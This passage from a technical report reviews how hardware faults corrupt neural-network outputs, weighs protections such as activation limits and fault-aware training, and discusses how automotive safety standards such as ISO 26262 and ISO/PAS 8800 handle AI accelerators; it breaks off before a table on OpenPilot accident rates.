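Suppose the limit is 45 and a fault turns an activation of 0.7 into 10³⁰. Ranger changes the faulty value to 45, which is 44.3 too high, while clipping changes it to 0, which is 0.7 too low. Ranger would come closer if the correct value were 40, but most activations are well below the maximum, so clipping usually comes closer.

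The difference was largest for faults in weights. One wrong weight can push a whole grid of activations over the limit. Ranger then fills the grid with maximum values, while clipping sets it to zero, as if the filter had found nothing. With clipping or Backflip, faults in weights changed the answer in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, less than a fiftieth of the rate without protection. Ranger was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. For faults in activations, clipping and Backflip reduced the rate to below 0.5 per cent, and Ranger also worked well except in AlexNet.

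The limits also detected about 99 per cent or more of the faults that changed an answer, because these faults each pushed at least one activation outside its limits. In VGG-16, about 18 per cent of the alarms after faults in activations were false, because the network still classified the image correctly.

Geissler and colleagues also examined how serious the remaining mistakes were. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures from traffic cameras and counted a mistake as safety-critical if the network mistook a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for background. The limits reduced critical and harmless mistakes about equally. Clipping and Backflip prevented more than 99 per cent of the cases in which corrupted weights made the network mistake a pedestrian for a car.

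Their argument rests on a formula for the probability of a loss from one type of fault:

P_loss = P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)]

P_failure is the probability that the fault occurs, and the other two terms are the probabilities of detecting it and of correcting its effect. If detection and mitigation each succeed 99 per cent of the time, P_loss is about 2 per cent of P_failure. The researchers treat P_failure as a fixed property of the hardware, but the chip also influences the other two probabilities because it determines what the errors look like.

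They tested only flipped bits in weights and activations, mostly in the sign and exponent bits. A wrong value within the limits passes through unchanged. In Tung and colleagues' simulations of a data-centre GPU, about half of all wrong values were zeros, which a limit on large values can't catch. The special code "not a number" is also hard to catch because it has no size to compare with a limit. Geissler and colleagues assume that when this code or an infinite value appears, the system can repeat the calculation in time or switch to a backup, such as an emergency stop.

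### Training with faults

Fault-aware training injects errors into a network while it learns. Zahid and colleagues did this by adding a layer to the training software that randomly replaces whole channels with a fixed value. They got the best results by injecting faults in only one layer during each pass through the training data.

Once each network was trained, the researchers forced every channel in turn to each possible wrong value and recorded the lowest accuracy. They could test every case because a network has far fewer channels than weights. The table gives results for a small network that classifies photographs into ten categories and a larger one that uses the ImageNet collection.

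| Network | Training | Accuracy without faults | Lowest accuracy with one stuck channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 84.6% | 50.8% |
| Small | With faults | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| Larger | Ordinary | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Larger | With faults | 54.2% | 49.9% |

Training with injected faults adds no computation when the network is used, and in these experiments it did not reduce normal accuracy. But the protection depends on the type of fault used in training. When Zahid's team used a form of dropout that switches off whole channels, the networks tolerated stuck channels about as well as those trained with injected faults. The dropout networks did worse than the fault-trained ones when the fault affected the same pixel in every channel. In one network, the lowest accuracy with such a fault was 64.9 per cent after ordinary training, 82.5 per cent after dropout and 86.6 per cent after training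 with the matching fault.

The right fault to train with depends on how the accelerator divides up the work. In one design that Zahid and colleagues describe, each processing unit calculates complete channels of a single layer, so a defect corrupts channels in that layer only. In another, the same units calculate every layer in turn, so a defect corrupts channels throughout the network. A design in which each unit calculates one pixel for all channels would produce a different pattern of errors.

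Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found a similar dependence when they developed a protected classifier called DieHardNet. Injecting single wrong values during training did not make the classifier more reliable. Injecting blocks of wrong values, a pattern seen in beam tests on GPUs, improved reliability as much as injecting a mixture of all the patterns. The injections lengthened training by up to 30 per cent.

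Training can also adapt a network to a particular defective chip. Liu and colleagues describe bypassing a broken unit in an accelerator, so that it contributes zero, and then retraining the network to compensate. This can recover much of the lost accuracy, but every chip with a different defect needs its own retraining, which takes time and requires data that may no longer be available once the product is in use.

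### Five protections on the same networks

Studies usually test a protection on their own choice of networks and faults, which makes the results hard to compare. At the Politecnico di Torino, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, therefore tested five protections on the same five image classifiers. Two of them were Ranger and triplication of every neuron's calculation. The other three were:

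- Adaptive Clipper, which puts limits on the activation functions and then retrains the network;
- Swap ReLU6, which caps activations at 6 and applies the cap before normalisation, so that a huge value can't distort the normalised results;
- a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of three neighbouring values.

They injected two kinds of error in software: a single flipped bit in a weight, and a cluster of wrong activations in a pattern that imitates faulty arithmetic units in a GPU. The table shows how much of its fault-free accuracy ResNet18 lost when the flip hit the top exponent bit of a weight and when the clusters were most frequent.

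| Protection | Estimated extra computation | Accuracy lost, flipped weight bit | Accuracy lost, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.5% | 18.9% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 0.3% | 24.2% | 11.3% |
| Ranger | 0.65% | 24.8% | 9.8% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 0.3% | 50.0% | 8.4% |
| Median filter | 0.65% | 15.5% | 26.8% |
| Triplication | 200% | 0% | 11.9% |

Swap ReLU6 had the smallest relative loss of accuracy from clusters but made flipped weight bits more harmful than with no protection. The median filter did the opposite. Swap ReLU6 also lowered the network's fault-free accuracy from 85.7 to 77.0 per cent, so its small relative loss does not mean it gave the most correct answers.

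Triplication eliminated the effect of a flipped bit in a weight, because each copy had its own weights. It was much less effective against clusters, since a majority vote works only if at least two copies are right. In SqueezeNet, another of the classifiers, triplication reduced the loss caused by clusters from 37.9 per cent to only 37.4 per cent. Ranger reduced the same loss to 13.1 per cent with about 2 per cent more computation.

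Ranger hardly helped MobileNet V2 against flipped weight bits, because that network already caps its activations at 6. MnasNet lost slightly more accuracy from clusters with Ranger than without it. The median filter was unusable for three of the five networks, including MobileNet V2, where it reduced accuracy without faults from 79.0 to 54.5 per cent.

Across the five networks, Adaptive Clipper had an estimated overhead of 0.3 to 3.5 per cent, and Ranger had one of 0.65 to 7.5 per cent. Esposito and colleagues counted operations rather than measuring running time, so the actual overhead on a GPU could differ.

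### How the ranking reversed

The same team had already found that the method of injecting faults can change which protection looks best. In December 2024, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues compared fault injection at two levels in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. They flipped bits in the network's weights or activations at the application level, and altered the instructions that the GPU executes at the instruction level, which is closer to what a defective circuit does.

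They tested Ranger, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6 on three classifiers. For the instruction-level tests, they simulated permanent faults on an NVIDIA RTX 3060 Ti by holding one bit at 0 or 1, either in a register or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit. Each fault affected one thread on one streaming multiprocessor. The 10,496 runs with register faults and 1,536 runs with arithmetic-unit faults took about 96 hours. The application-level tests took about three hours on a computer cluster.

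To make the comparison fair, they counted how often each stuck bit changed a value and divided that count by the number of times the program used the register. They then flipped bits in weights and activations at similar rates. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 at an error rate of about one in 100,000.

| Protection | No faults | Flipped activation bits | Flipped weight bits | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
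|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 88.1% | 80.4% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 84.1% | 76.0% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| None | 88.1% | 74.0% | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 72.8% | 71.0% | 30.6% | 71.7% |

Both application-level tests ranked the four versions of the network in the same order, with Ranger first and Swap ReLU6 last. The instruction-level test produced the reverse order. A designer who relied on the application-level tests would choose Ranger, and the resulting network would be 25 percentage points less accurate under this kind of defect than one with no protection.

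The paper does not explain why Ranger did so badly. One possibility is that Ranger runs on the same faulty chip as the model. Ranger compares every activation with its limits, and a defective arithmetic unit may corrupt these comparisons too. Tests that flip bits in a weight can't reveal this problem because Ranger itself always works correctly in them.

Faults also appeared less dangerous at the application level, where at most 10 per cent changed the network's answer and none caused a crash. At the instruction level, up to 31 per cent changed the answer, and up to 47.5 per cent of faults in registers caused a crash or hang.

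Esposito and colleagues' conclusion that instruction-level tests change the ranking "completely" is too strong as a general statement. For LeNet5, Adaptive Clipper was the best choice in all three tests at the same error rate. For ResNet18 at a tenth of that rate, Ranger was again the best protection against faults in arithmetic units. The results for MobileNet V2 are unclear, because the paper names different winners in its discussion and its conclusion. It also doesn't state how many faults each accuracy figure is based on, so chance may explain some of the differences.

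Still, one clear reversal shows that a good result at the application level does not guarantee a good one at the instruction level. The instruction-level tests were simulations that covered a single thread on one type of GPU and left out the schedulers.

### From simulated faults to a real chip

DieHardNet is one of the few protected networks that researchers have tested at both levels and in a neutron beam. It combines fault-aware training with activations capped at 6, a cap before normalisation, and a filter that removes "not a number" values. Without faults, it correctly classified 91.3 per cent of a standard set of photographs in ten categories, compared with 92.2 per cent for the unprotected network.

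In application-level tests on these photographs, injected errors lowered the unprotected network's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points and the protected network's by 5.9. The instruction-level and beam tests measured how often faults changed the network's answer. The table shows how many times more often this happened without protection.

| Test | Critical errors without protection, relative to DieHardNet |
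|---|---|
| Instruction level, 10 categories | 106 times |
| Instruction level, 100 categories | 6 times |
| Neutron beam, Pascal GPU | 3.5 times |
| Neutron beam, Ampere GPU with ECC | 2.7 times |
| Neutron beam, Ampere GPU without ECC | 1.2 times |

The factor of 106 is very uncertain. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected 2,000 faults into each network, and only two of them (0.1 per cent) changed DieHardNet's answer. One more would have lowered the factor to about 70, and one fewer would have raised it to about 210. Even the more reliable factor of 6 is well above the results from the beam.

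Part of the difference between the two GPUs comes from the protection. The filter for "not a number" values uses additional registers. On the Pascal GPU, the network already occupied all the available hardware, so the filter could run only when some of it became free. The Ampere GPU had spare capacity and ran the filter in parallel, which exposed more circuits to the neutrons. Without ECC, tolerable SDCs were 35 per cent more frequent with the protection than without it.

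The paper's summary table also overstates DieHardNet's protection relative to the beam results. The table lists coverage of 93.22 per cent of critical SDCs, but this figure comes from comparing DieHardNet's critical errors with its own tolerable errors. DieHardNet reduced critical errors by 63 per cent compared with the unprotected network on the same GPU.

Earlier protections in the same table show a similar gap between simulations and beam tests. The four methods without a beam test, including Ranger and the fault-aware training of Zahid's team, have reported success rates of 98 to 99 per cent. The three earlier methods with a beam test, two based on checksums and one on limiting values in pooling layers, achieved between 60 and 88 per cent. The studies used different networks and chips, which could also explain the gap.

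A protection that works on a model in software may therefore fail on a given chip. Software tests are useful for rejecting weak methods quickly, and they are often the only practical way to test many faults. But before relying on a protection, a manufacturer would need to test it on the intended chip, with the errors that chip produces and with the protection's own code exposed to them. Moving the same network to a newer GPU would mean repeating at least some of these tests, since DieHardNet's results differed clearly between two GPUs from the same company.

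## What safety standards ask of AI and its hardware

No manufacturer can build a chip that never fails, so safety standards limit how often a fault may lead to danger and how many faults may go undetected. Cars are the clearest example, because separate standards now cover their electronics and their AI. The oldest, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), addresses malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

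### Safety levels for cars

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker first rates how dangerous each possible malfunction would be. The rating has three parts, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
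- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together, the three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Hazards below level A get the label QM, for "quality management", instead of an ASIL. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result as long as none of them is zero.

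| Sum of the ratings | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | An airbag inflates without a crash |
| 9 | ASIL C | Some kinds of unintended braking |
| 8 | ASIL B | The brake lights fail |
| 7 | ASIL A | The rear lights fail on both sides |
| 6 or less | QM | – |

Automation can raise the ASIL assigned to the same malfunction. Suppose a steering error could kill someone (S3) in a common situation (E4). If an attentive driver can easily correct it (C1), the ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. If nobody is ready to take the wheel (C3), they add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

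### Failure rates and coverage

Part 5 of the standard's current edition (ISO, 2018) covers hardware. It requires carmakers either to estimate how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake without cause", or to examine each possible cause of a dangerous failure separately. For the estimate, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives targets of 10 FIT (failures per billion hours) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. At 10 FIT, a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have three or four such failures a year.

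Besides having a low failure rate, the hardware must detect or control most of its faults. Engineers call the share it catches the diagnostic coverage. For ASIL D, the chip maker Renesas gives a target of over 99 per cent for single-point faults, which can cause danger by themselves, and over 90 per cent for latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. For example, a broken clock monitor causes no harm until the clock also fails.

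The single-point fault metric (SPFM) measures this protection:

SPFM = 1 − λ_d / λ

Here λ is the rate of all safety-related faults, and λ_d is the rate of those that can cause danger by themselves and that no safety mechanism catches. The table applies the formula to a communication chip for cars, using figures from Texas Instruments' *Summary of ISO 26262 Safety Metrics at Device Level* (2021).

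| | Permanent faults in the silicon | Transient faults in the silicon | Permanent faults in the package | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related faults (FIT) | 8.13 | 1.20 | 9.74 | 19.08 |
| Dangerous faults that nothing catches (FIT) | 2.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3.67 |
| SPFM | 69.4% | 50.0% | 94.1% | 80.8% |

The chip's 3.67 FIT is well below the limit of 10, but its SPFM of 80.8 per cent is far below the target of 99. It could still be used in an ASIL D system, since the targets apply to the complete function and the carmaker can add checks outside the chip. A large AI chip could meet the SPFM target but exceed the FIT limit. If its safety-related faults add up to 5,000 FIT and it catches 99 per cent of them, 50 FIT remain.

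A safety mechanism counts towards these figures only if it deals with the fault before the fault can cause harm. Rerunning a network after an error therefore counts only if the second answer arrives in time.

The requirements are looser for ASIL B. For ASIL C and D, two clauses of ISO's Part 5 require developers to take the target values into account when they set requirements for individual hardware parts. For ASIL B, both clauses are only recommendations. This affects AI because a driving system's perception software is rated ASIL B, while brakes and steering are rated ASIL D, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026).

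### How a network's resilience enters the calculation

Faults that cannot cause danger count as safe in these calculations, so a network that masks many faults makes its chip look safer. Chip makers often have to guess the share of safe faults because they don't know what software their customers will run. By default, Texas Instruments assumes that no permanent faults are safe and that half of all transient faults in digital logic and certain memories are safe. The table's figure of exactly 50 per cent for transient faults probably comes from the same assumption.

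Replacing such a default with test results for a particular network can change the outcome completely. For example, an accelerator's logic might have 1,000 FIT of transient faults, and its safety mechanisms might catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones.

| Assumption about the network | Dangerous faults | Left after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the faults are safe | 500 FIT | 50 FIT |
| 98 per cent are safe, as in many tests with single flipped bits | 20 FIT | 2 FIT |
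| The same test result, corrected for faults that corrupt many values | 71 to 173 FIT | 7 to 17 FIT |

The correction uses the factors of 3.53 and 8.66 that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found for one object detector on one GPU, so it is only an illustration. But it shows that the same chip could miss the ASIL D target, meet it easily or land on either side of it, depending on how the manufacturer tested the network.

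### Parts certified separately

Most chip makers develop a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context (SEooC). The manufacturer assumes certain conditions of use, calculates the failure rates under them and passes both on to the customer. In 2025, for example, Andes Technology announced ASIL D certification for its D45-SE processor core, which runs in lockstep with a second copy and has error-correcting code (ECC). Andreasyan and colleagues cite the certification as evidence that the open RISC-V design is ready for use in cars.

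The assumptions can be specific. Texas Instruments lists the temperature, the power consumption and the pattern of use over the product's life, and assumes the neutron flux at sea level in New York City. The flux is several times higher in the mountains, so a car always kept there will have more soft errors than the calculation predicts.

Part 5 requires the company that builds the part into its own hardware to verify that the assumptions hold. Companies that share the development can also divide the failure budget among themselves. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a control unit with 3 FIT, which would use up almost a third of an ASIL D budget. This figure is cautious because it includes faults that might never violate a safety goal. The same paper warns that self-driving cars need so much more powerful hardware than earlier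 control systems did that many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome or impossible to apply.

ISO 26262 brings hardware and software together at one point, the hardware-software interface specification. Developers must describe every safety-related dependency between the two in it, and the hardware and software teams are jointly responsible for verifying it. If a chip's failure rate relies on a network masking 98 per cent of faults, that seems to be such a dependency. However, the published scope and requirements of Part 5 do not mention neural networks, so developers have to recognise the dependency themselves. Whether separate certification is enough for AI is disputed.

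### An AI accelerator measured against ASIL D

*Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result for a chip can depend on the network it runs. The Ethos-U55 is a small commercial design used in chips for wearables, medical devices and cameras that monitor drivers. The team simulated its circuits in four sizes and injected more than two million faults for each of three networks, two that classified images and one that recognised speech.

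The researchers assumed a limit of 10 FIT for the whole chipset of a self-driving car and gave the accelerator a share proportional to its area. All four versions met the targets for ASIL B and C but not the one for ASIL D. The researchers counted only silent errors that changed the network's answer and assumed that ECC or a similar method protected the memory.

The rate of silent errors varied significantly between networks. It was lowest for CifarNet, a small image classifier, and highest for the speech network on every version of the accelerator. The parts of the chip that caused the most errors also changed with the network and the number of arithmetic units. Error rates were on average 3.3 times lower with 7-nanometre manufacturing technology than with 16-nanometre technology.

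The paper's comparisons between networks are more reliable than its figures for how far they are from the ASIL D target. The introduction gives an error rate below the limit, but the paper later says every version reaches or exceeds that limit. The paper also divides the budget by chip area, a convention other researchers have used, but a carmaker could divide it differently.

Full duplication would have doubled the accelerator's area. Tyagi and colleagues calculated that the accelerator could meet ASIL D with 38 per cent more area if the designer duplicated two sensitive blocks and used sturdier storage cells in two others. They warn that a scheme designed around a few networks may not protect others well enough. A chip maker who certifies such an accelerator separately would therefore have to state which networks the result covers, or allow for the most vulnerable one.

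### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This was a reasonable limit for brakes and airbags, but a driving system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. A camera may not see a pedestrian against a low sun, or a network may not recognise a person in an unusual costume. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers these shortcomings and foreseeable misuse.

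The same accident can therefore fall under different standards, depending on its cause.

| Why the car misses a pedestrian | Type of problem | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in the accelerator corrupts the result | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 |
| The software that resizes the image contains a bug | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 |
| The camera cannot cope with a low sun | Insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
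| The training data contained too few pedestrians at night | Insufficiency of an AI model | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

This division helps to organise the work, but some errors have two causes. A network may recognise a pedestrian at night by such a narrow margin that a small hardware error changes its answer. The same hardware error would be harmless in daylight, and without it the network would have been right at night too.

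### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the first of these car standards written specifically for AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary form of standard. ISO (2024) says ISO/PAS 8800 covers dangerous behaviour of a vehicle due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Its stated scope therefore includes both the quality of the model and faults in the chip.

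The specification (ISO, 2024) leaves much of the hardware work to ISO 26262. According to its introduction, it handles malfunctions by "tailoring or extending relevant clauses" of ISO 26262, and insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. Most of its own material concerns insufficiencies. It includes a model of how errors in AI systems arise, a safety life cycle, and methods for deriving requirements, managing data and testing. ISO describes the part on safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies".

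The table of contents suggests the same. It has a long chapter on data, with nine subsections on the life cycle of datasets, but no chapter or annex has "hardware" in its title. Several could still cover chip faults under a broader heading. One section covers error concepts and fault models, another compares virtual with physical testing, and an annex examines gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Two others list protective measures in the design of AI systems.

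Under the specification, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a kind of safety case. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. Developers can include beam tests or fault injection on the intended chip in their argument, but two developers could follow the same specification and provide very different amounts of hardware evidence.

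*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) shows how assessors might divide the work between the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the AI system as a whole and the trained model. ISO 26262 would cover the complete vehicle function, all elements without AI, and any component of the AI system that is not a model. This division puts the network's weights under ISO/PAS 8800 and the memory that stores them under ISO 26262, even though a flipped bit in that memory changes the weights.

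Skoglund and colleagues applied their approach to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery and, in the worst case, set off a runaway rise in temperature. A simple monitor without AI therefore checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The strictest safety requirements apply to the monitor instead of the network only if the monitor can intervene whichever way the network fails. Otherwise, some of those requirements still apply to the network.

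The researchers tested the network by injecting faults into its sensor readings. This is useful evidence about a broken sensor, but it does not show how the network would behave if the chip corrupted its weights or calculations.

### Accelerators without a safety level

ISO 26262's failure-rate targets do not apply to hardware rated QM. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, many of the parts that support machine learning in driver assistance, including embedded AI accelerators, have this rating. Andreasyan and colleagues put perception at ASIL B. Both can be true, because the level depends on what the function does and how far the driver remains responsible.

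Abbaspour and colleagues examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that the car misidentifies a smaller road nearby as the motorway. They rated this S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore QM. Their main justification was that the driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable. They concede that this is a weak safeguard, since drivers may not know exactly which conditions are safe for the feature.

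ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore argue that AI parts with a QM rating need a full analysis under ISO 21448 and, if it reveals a hazard, under ISO/PAS 8800 as well. Their nine example requirements for the motorway feature cover poor weather, failed sensors, loss of calibration and outdated maps, but not calculation errors in the accelerator. An accelerator's QM rating could thus leave it without a failure-rate target under ISO 26262, while the additional analysis covers only the model and its sensors.

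### Revisions under way in late 2026

ISO is revising ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A 12-week ballot on a draft of the new ISO 26262 Part 5, which covers hardware, is due to open on 14 October 2026. The draft's stated scope is unchanged from 2018 and excludes nominal performance.

The certification company UL expected the third edition of ISO 26262 to appear in 2027 and to align with ISO/PAS 8800. Its January 2024 forecast, *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262*, describes planned changes for machine learning in Part 6, which covers software, along with guidelines for training data. If the forecast is right, ISO 26262 will treat neural networks mainly as software, and their link to the hardware calculation will still depend on the interface between software and hardware.

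A separate project may provide practical examples. The German standards body DIN lists a technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, with a start date of June 2026. The report will probably take some time to appear.

### Other industries

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems in industry. Railways and industrial machinery have their own versions, but aviation does not use IEC 61508 as its reference. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, compares safety levels across industries. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), and aviation has five design assurance levels (E to A). The paper puts the probability of a dangerous failure in the most critical systems at around one in a billion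 per hour, or 1 FIT.

They contrast this with the 99 per cent accuracy that counts as excellent for many AI systems. A classifier that processes ten images a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes about 360 mistakes an hour. Few of these mistakes would be dangerous by themselves, because a driving system combines many images, but they can far outnumber hardware failures. In 2023, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found no generally accepted method for developing safety-critical systems with AI, and the first standards for doing so were drafts or very new.

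ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives general guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. It sorts AI by how the system uses it and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I technology. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several of the report's ideas to cars, including its patterns for redundant designs and its treatment of virtual and physical testing.

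Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its environment, and it mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. The wording is broad enough to include hardware faults, but the article sets no failure rate and does not specify whether a developer has to test the model on the chip that will run it.

The car standards also barely cover AI that runs in a data centre. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how a car interacts with outside AI that could affect the car's safety, but not how that AI is developed. If a car relied on a language model in a data centre, the carmaker would have to consider what happens when the model's answers are wrong. The data centre's operator can use the specification as a reference if no other guidance exists, but it does not require the operator to look for defective GPUs.

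## The case for assessing model and hardware together

The car standards can place a network's weights under one document and the memory that stores them under another. The argument for assessing the two together has five steps:

1. Hardware faults occur while AI systems are in service.
2. Some faults change a network's decision.
3. How often this happens depends on the combination of chip, software and model.
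4. Some of the changed decisions cause harm.
5. Evidence about the model alone therefore cannot limit the risk of harm.

Faults almost certainly occur in service. ByteDance's monitoring system found about 500 FIT of silent errors per GPU, and beam tests show that neutrons cause errors even in chips without defects. But the best counts come from data centres, so the rate in cars is less certain.

Many experiments also show that faults change decisions. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (2022), Laskar, Rahman and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers. In each of 3,000 trials per network, they flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer while the network processed an image it had previously classified correctly. The flips changed the answer in 0.6 per cent of trials in the most resilient network and 3.4 per cent in the least resilient. Real faults may do more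 damage, since a single fault in a GPU often corrupts a block of numbers.

It is harder to establish how much the chip matters for a given model, and how often a wrong output leads to an accident.

### The same weights on two chips

The rate of harmful failures from silent errors is a product of four numbers:

λ_harm = λ × p_SDC × p_critical × p_harm

where λ is the rate of raw faults, p_SDC the share of faults that silently corrupt the output, p_critical the share of those that change the decision, and p_harm the share of changed decisions that lead to harm. A test of the model alone can estimate how often an error changes the decision, but only for the kind of error that the tester chose. It provides no information about how often the chip produces such errors.

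In a hypothetical example, two chips, A and B, run the same weights and have the same rate of raw faults. Chip B protects its schedulers better, so fewer faults reach the output, and those that get through corrupt fewer numbers.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw faults | 1,000 FIT | 1,000 FIT |
| Share that become SDCs | 10% | 5% |
| Share of SDCs that are critical | 20% | 10% |
| Critical SDCs | 20 FIT | 5 FIT |

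With a budget of 10 FIT, the network passes on chip B and fails on chip A, although the weights are identical.

Which version of a model is safer can depend on the faults that a chip produces. In the fault-injection tests on ResNet18, the protection that worked best against flipped weight bits worked worst against a defective arithmetic unit. A manufacturer therefore cannot measure one factor for each chip and one for each model, and then multiply them. That would work only if the ratio between chips stayed the same for every model, for example if chip A always had four times as many critical errors as chip B.

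The severity of the mistakes also depends on where the fault occurs. Geissler and colleagues express the overall risk as

Risk = Σ P_loss(i) × Severity(i)

where i stands for a type of fault. In their tests with traffic-camera pictures, up to 41 per cent of the wrong answers from faulty weights were safety-critical, compared with up to 78 per cent of those from faulty activations. Faulty weights mostly made the network mistake other objects for cars, while faulty activations most often made it mistake objects for background. A chip that protects its weight memory but not its activation memory could thus make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them would be dangerous.

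The two-chip example counts every critical error against the budget. However, the targets for cars apply only to failures that violate a safety goal, so a manufacturer can exclude errors that the rest of the car corrects. If the car corrected three quarters of the critical errors, chip A's 20 FIT would fall to 5 FIT, and chip A would pass too.

### How a moving car absorbs errors

In closed-loop tests, the driving software controls a simulated car, and each decision affects what the sensors detect next. These tests can therefore show whether the car recovers from a wrong decision.

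Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) published an influential early study, *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They injected 2,400 random faults, one per run, into the results of GPU instructions while NVIDIA's driving software steered a simulated car on three motorway routes. In 1.9 per cent of runs, the fault silently changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering. The car recovered every time, without leaving its lane or coming within a metre of an obstacle.

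Jha and colleagues give several reasons for this. New sensor data arrive several times a second, so the software soon replaces a wrong result with a correct one. It also combines data from several sensors, tracks objects from frame to frame and smooths its commands to prevent sudden changes.

Tracking can reduce the effect of a brief error. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the software updates its estimate of the distance to an obstacle by combining 80 per cent of the old estimate with 20 per cent of the new measurement. The obstacle stays 30 metres ahead, and a fault turns one measurement into 80 metres. The estimate rises to 40 metres, then falls to 38 and 36.4 with the next two correct measurements. If the fault instead lasts for eight frames, the estimate reaches about 72 metres, and the car may not brake in time.

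The 2,400 runs produced no hazards, so we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 800 such faults cause one. For a chip with 1,000 FIT of these faults, the rate of hazardous faults would be at most about 1.25 FIT. Testing model, chip and car together can therefore also help a manufacturer by showing that a chip with many faults is still safe enough.

However, this limit applies only to similar driving and faults. The simulated car never changed lanes, and the researchers did not inject faults into schedulers. Another 7.35 per cent of runs ended in a software crash or hang, which the researchers expected a backup system to handle. For a chip with 1,000 FIT, this amounts to 73.5 FIT, so the backup would have to work in at least 87 per cent of cases to keep these failures alone below 10 FIT.

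### Why timing and duration matter

Jha and colleagues also searched Baidu's driving software for single errors that would be dangerous at a particular moment. They considered 41 kinds of extreme error, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, at each of 7,200 moments on three city routes. They selected and ran 561 of these 295,200 combinations, and 460 caused a hazard, usually an accident involving a pedestrian. All 561 fell within 68 moments, or less than 1 per cent of the driving time.

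The researchers measure the room for error as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In one of their examples, a car is accelerating on a motorway with a margin of 20 metres when another car moves into its lane and cuts the margin to 2 metres. A fault then triples the throttle command, and the cars collide. A fault that costs the car 5 metres would be harmless with a margin of 20 metres but not with a margin of 2.

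The researchers found no dangerous moment on one of the three city routes, where there was no other vehicle in the car's lane. On the other two, the car was vulnerable when a pedestrian had just come into view, when it was starting to brake, and in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow.

These 460 hazards are consistent with the motorway test, in which random faults caused no hazards. The 460 are about 1 in 640 of all the combinations. Only about 46 of the 2,400 random faults on the motorway changed the car's commands. If 1 in 640 of those changes were dangerous, the test would be expected to produce 0.07 hazards, so finding none is the normal result. This is only a rough check because the two tests used different software and routes.

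Longer faults are harder to recover from. In one run, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames in a row, about four seconds, and the car later braked enough to compensate. In another run, an equally long fault came too late for the car to stop.

More recent work has examined faults that persist. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system in which one neural network estimates the lanes, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path. The researchers flipped two bits in the network's weights during one-minute simulated drives and left them flipped. The table shows how often an accident followed.

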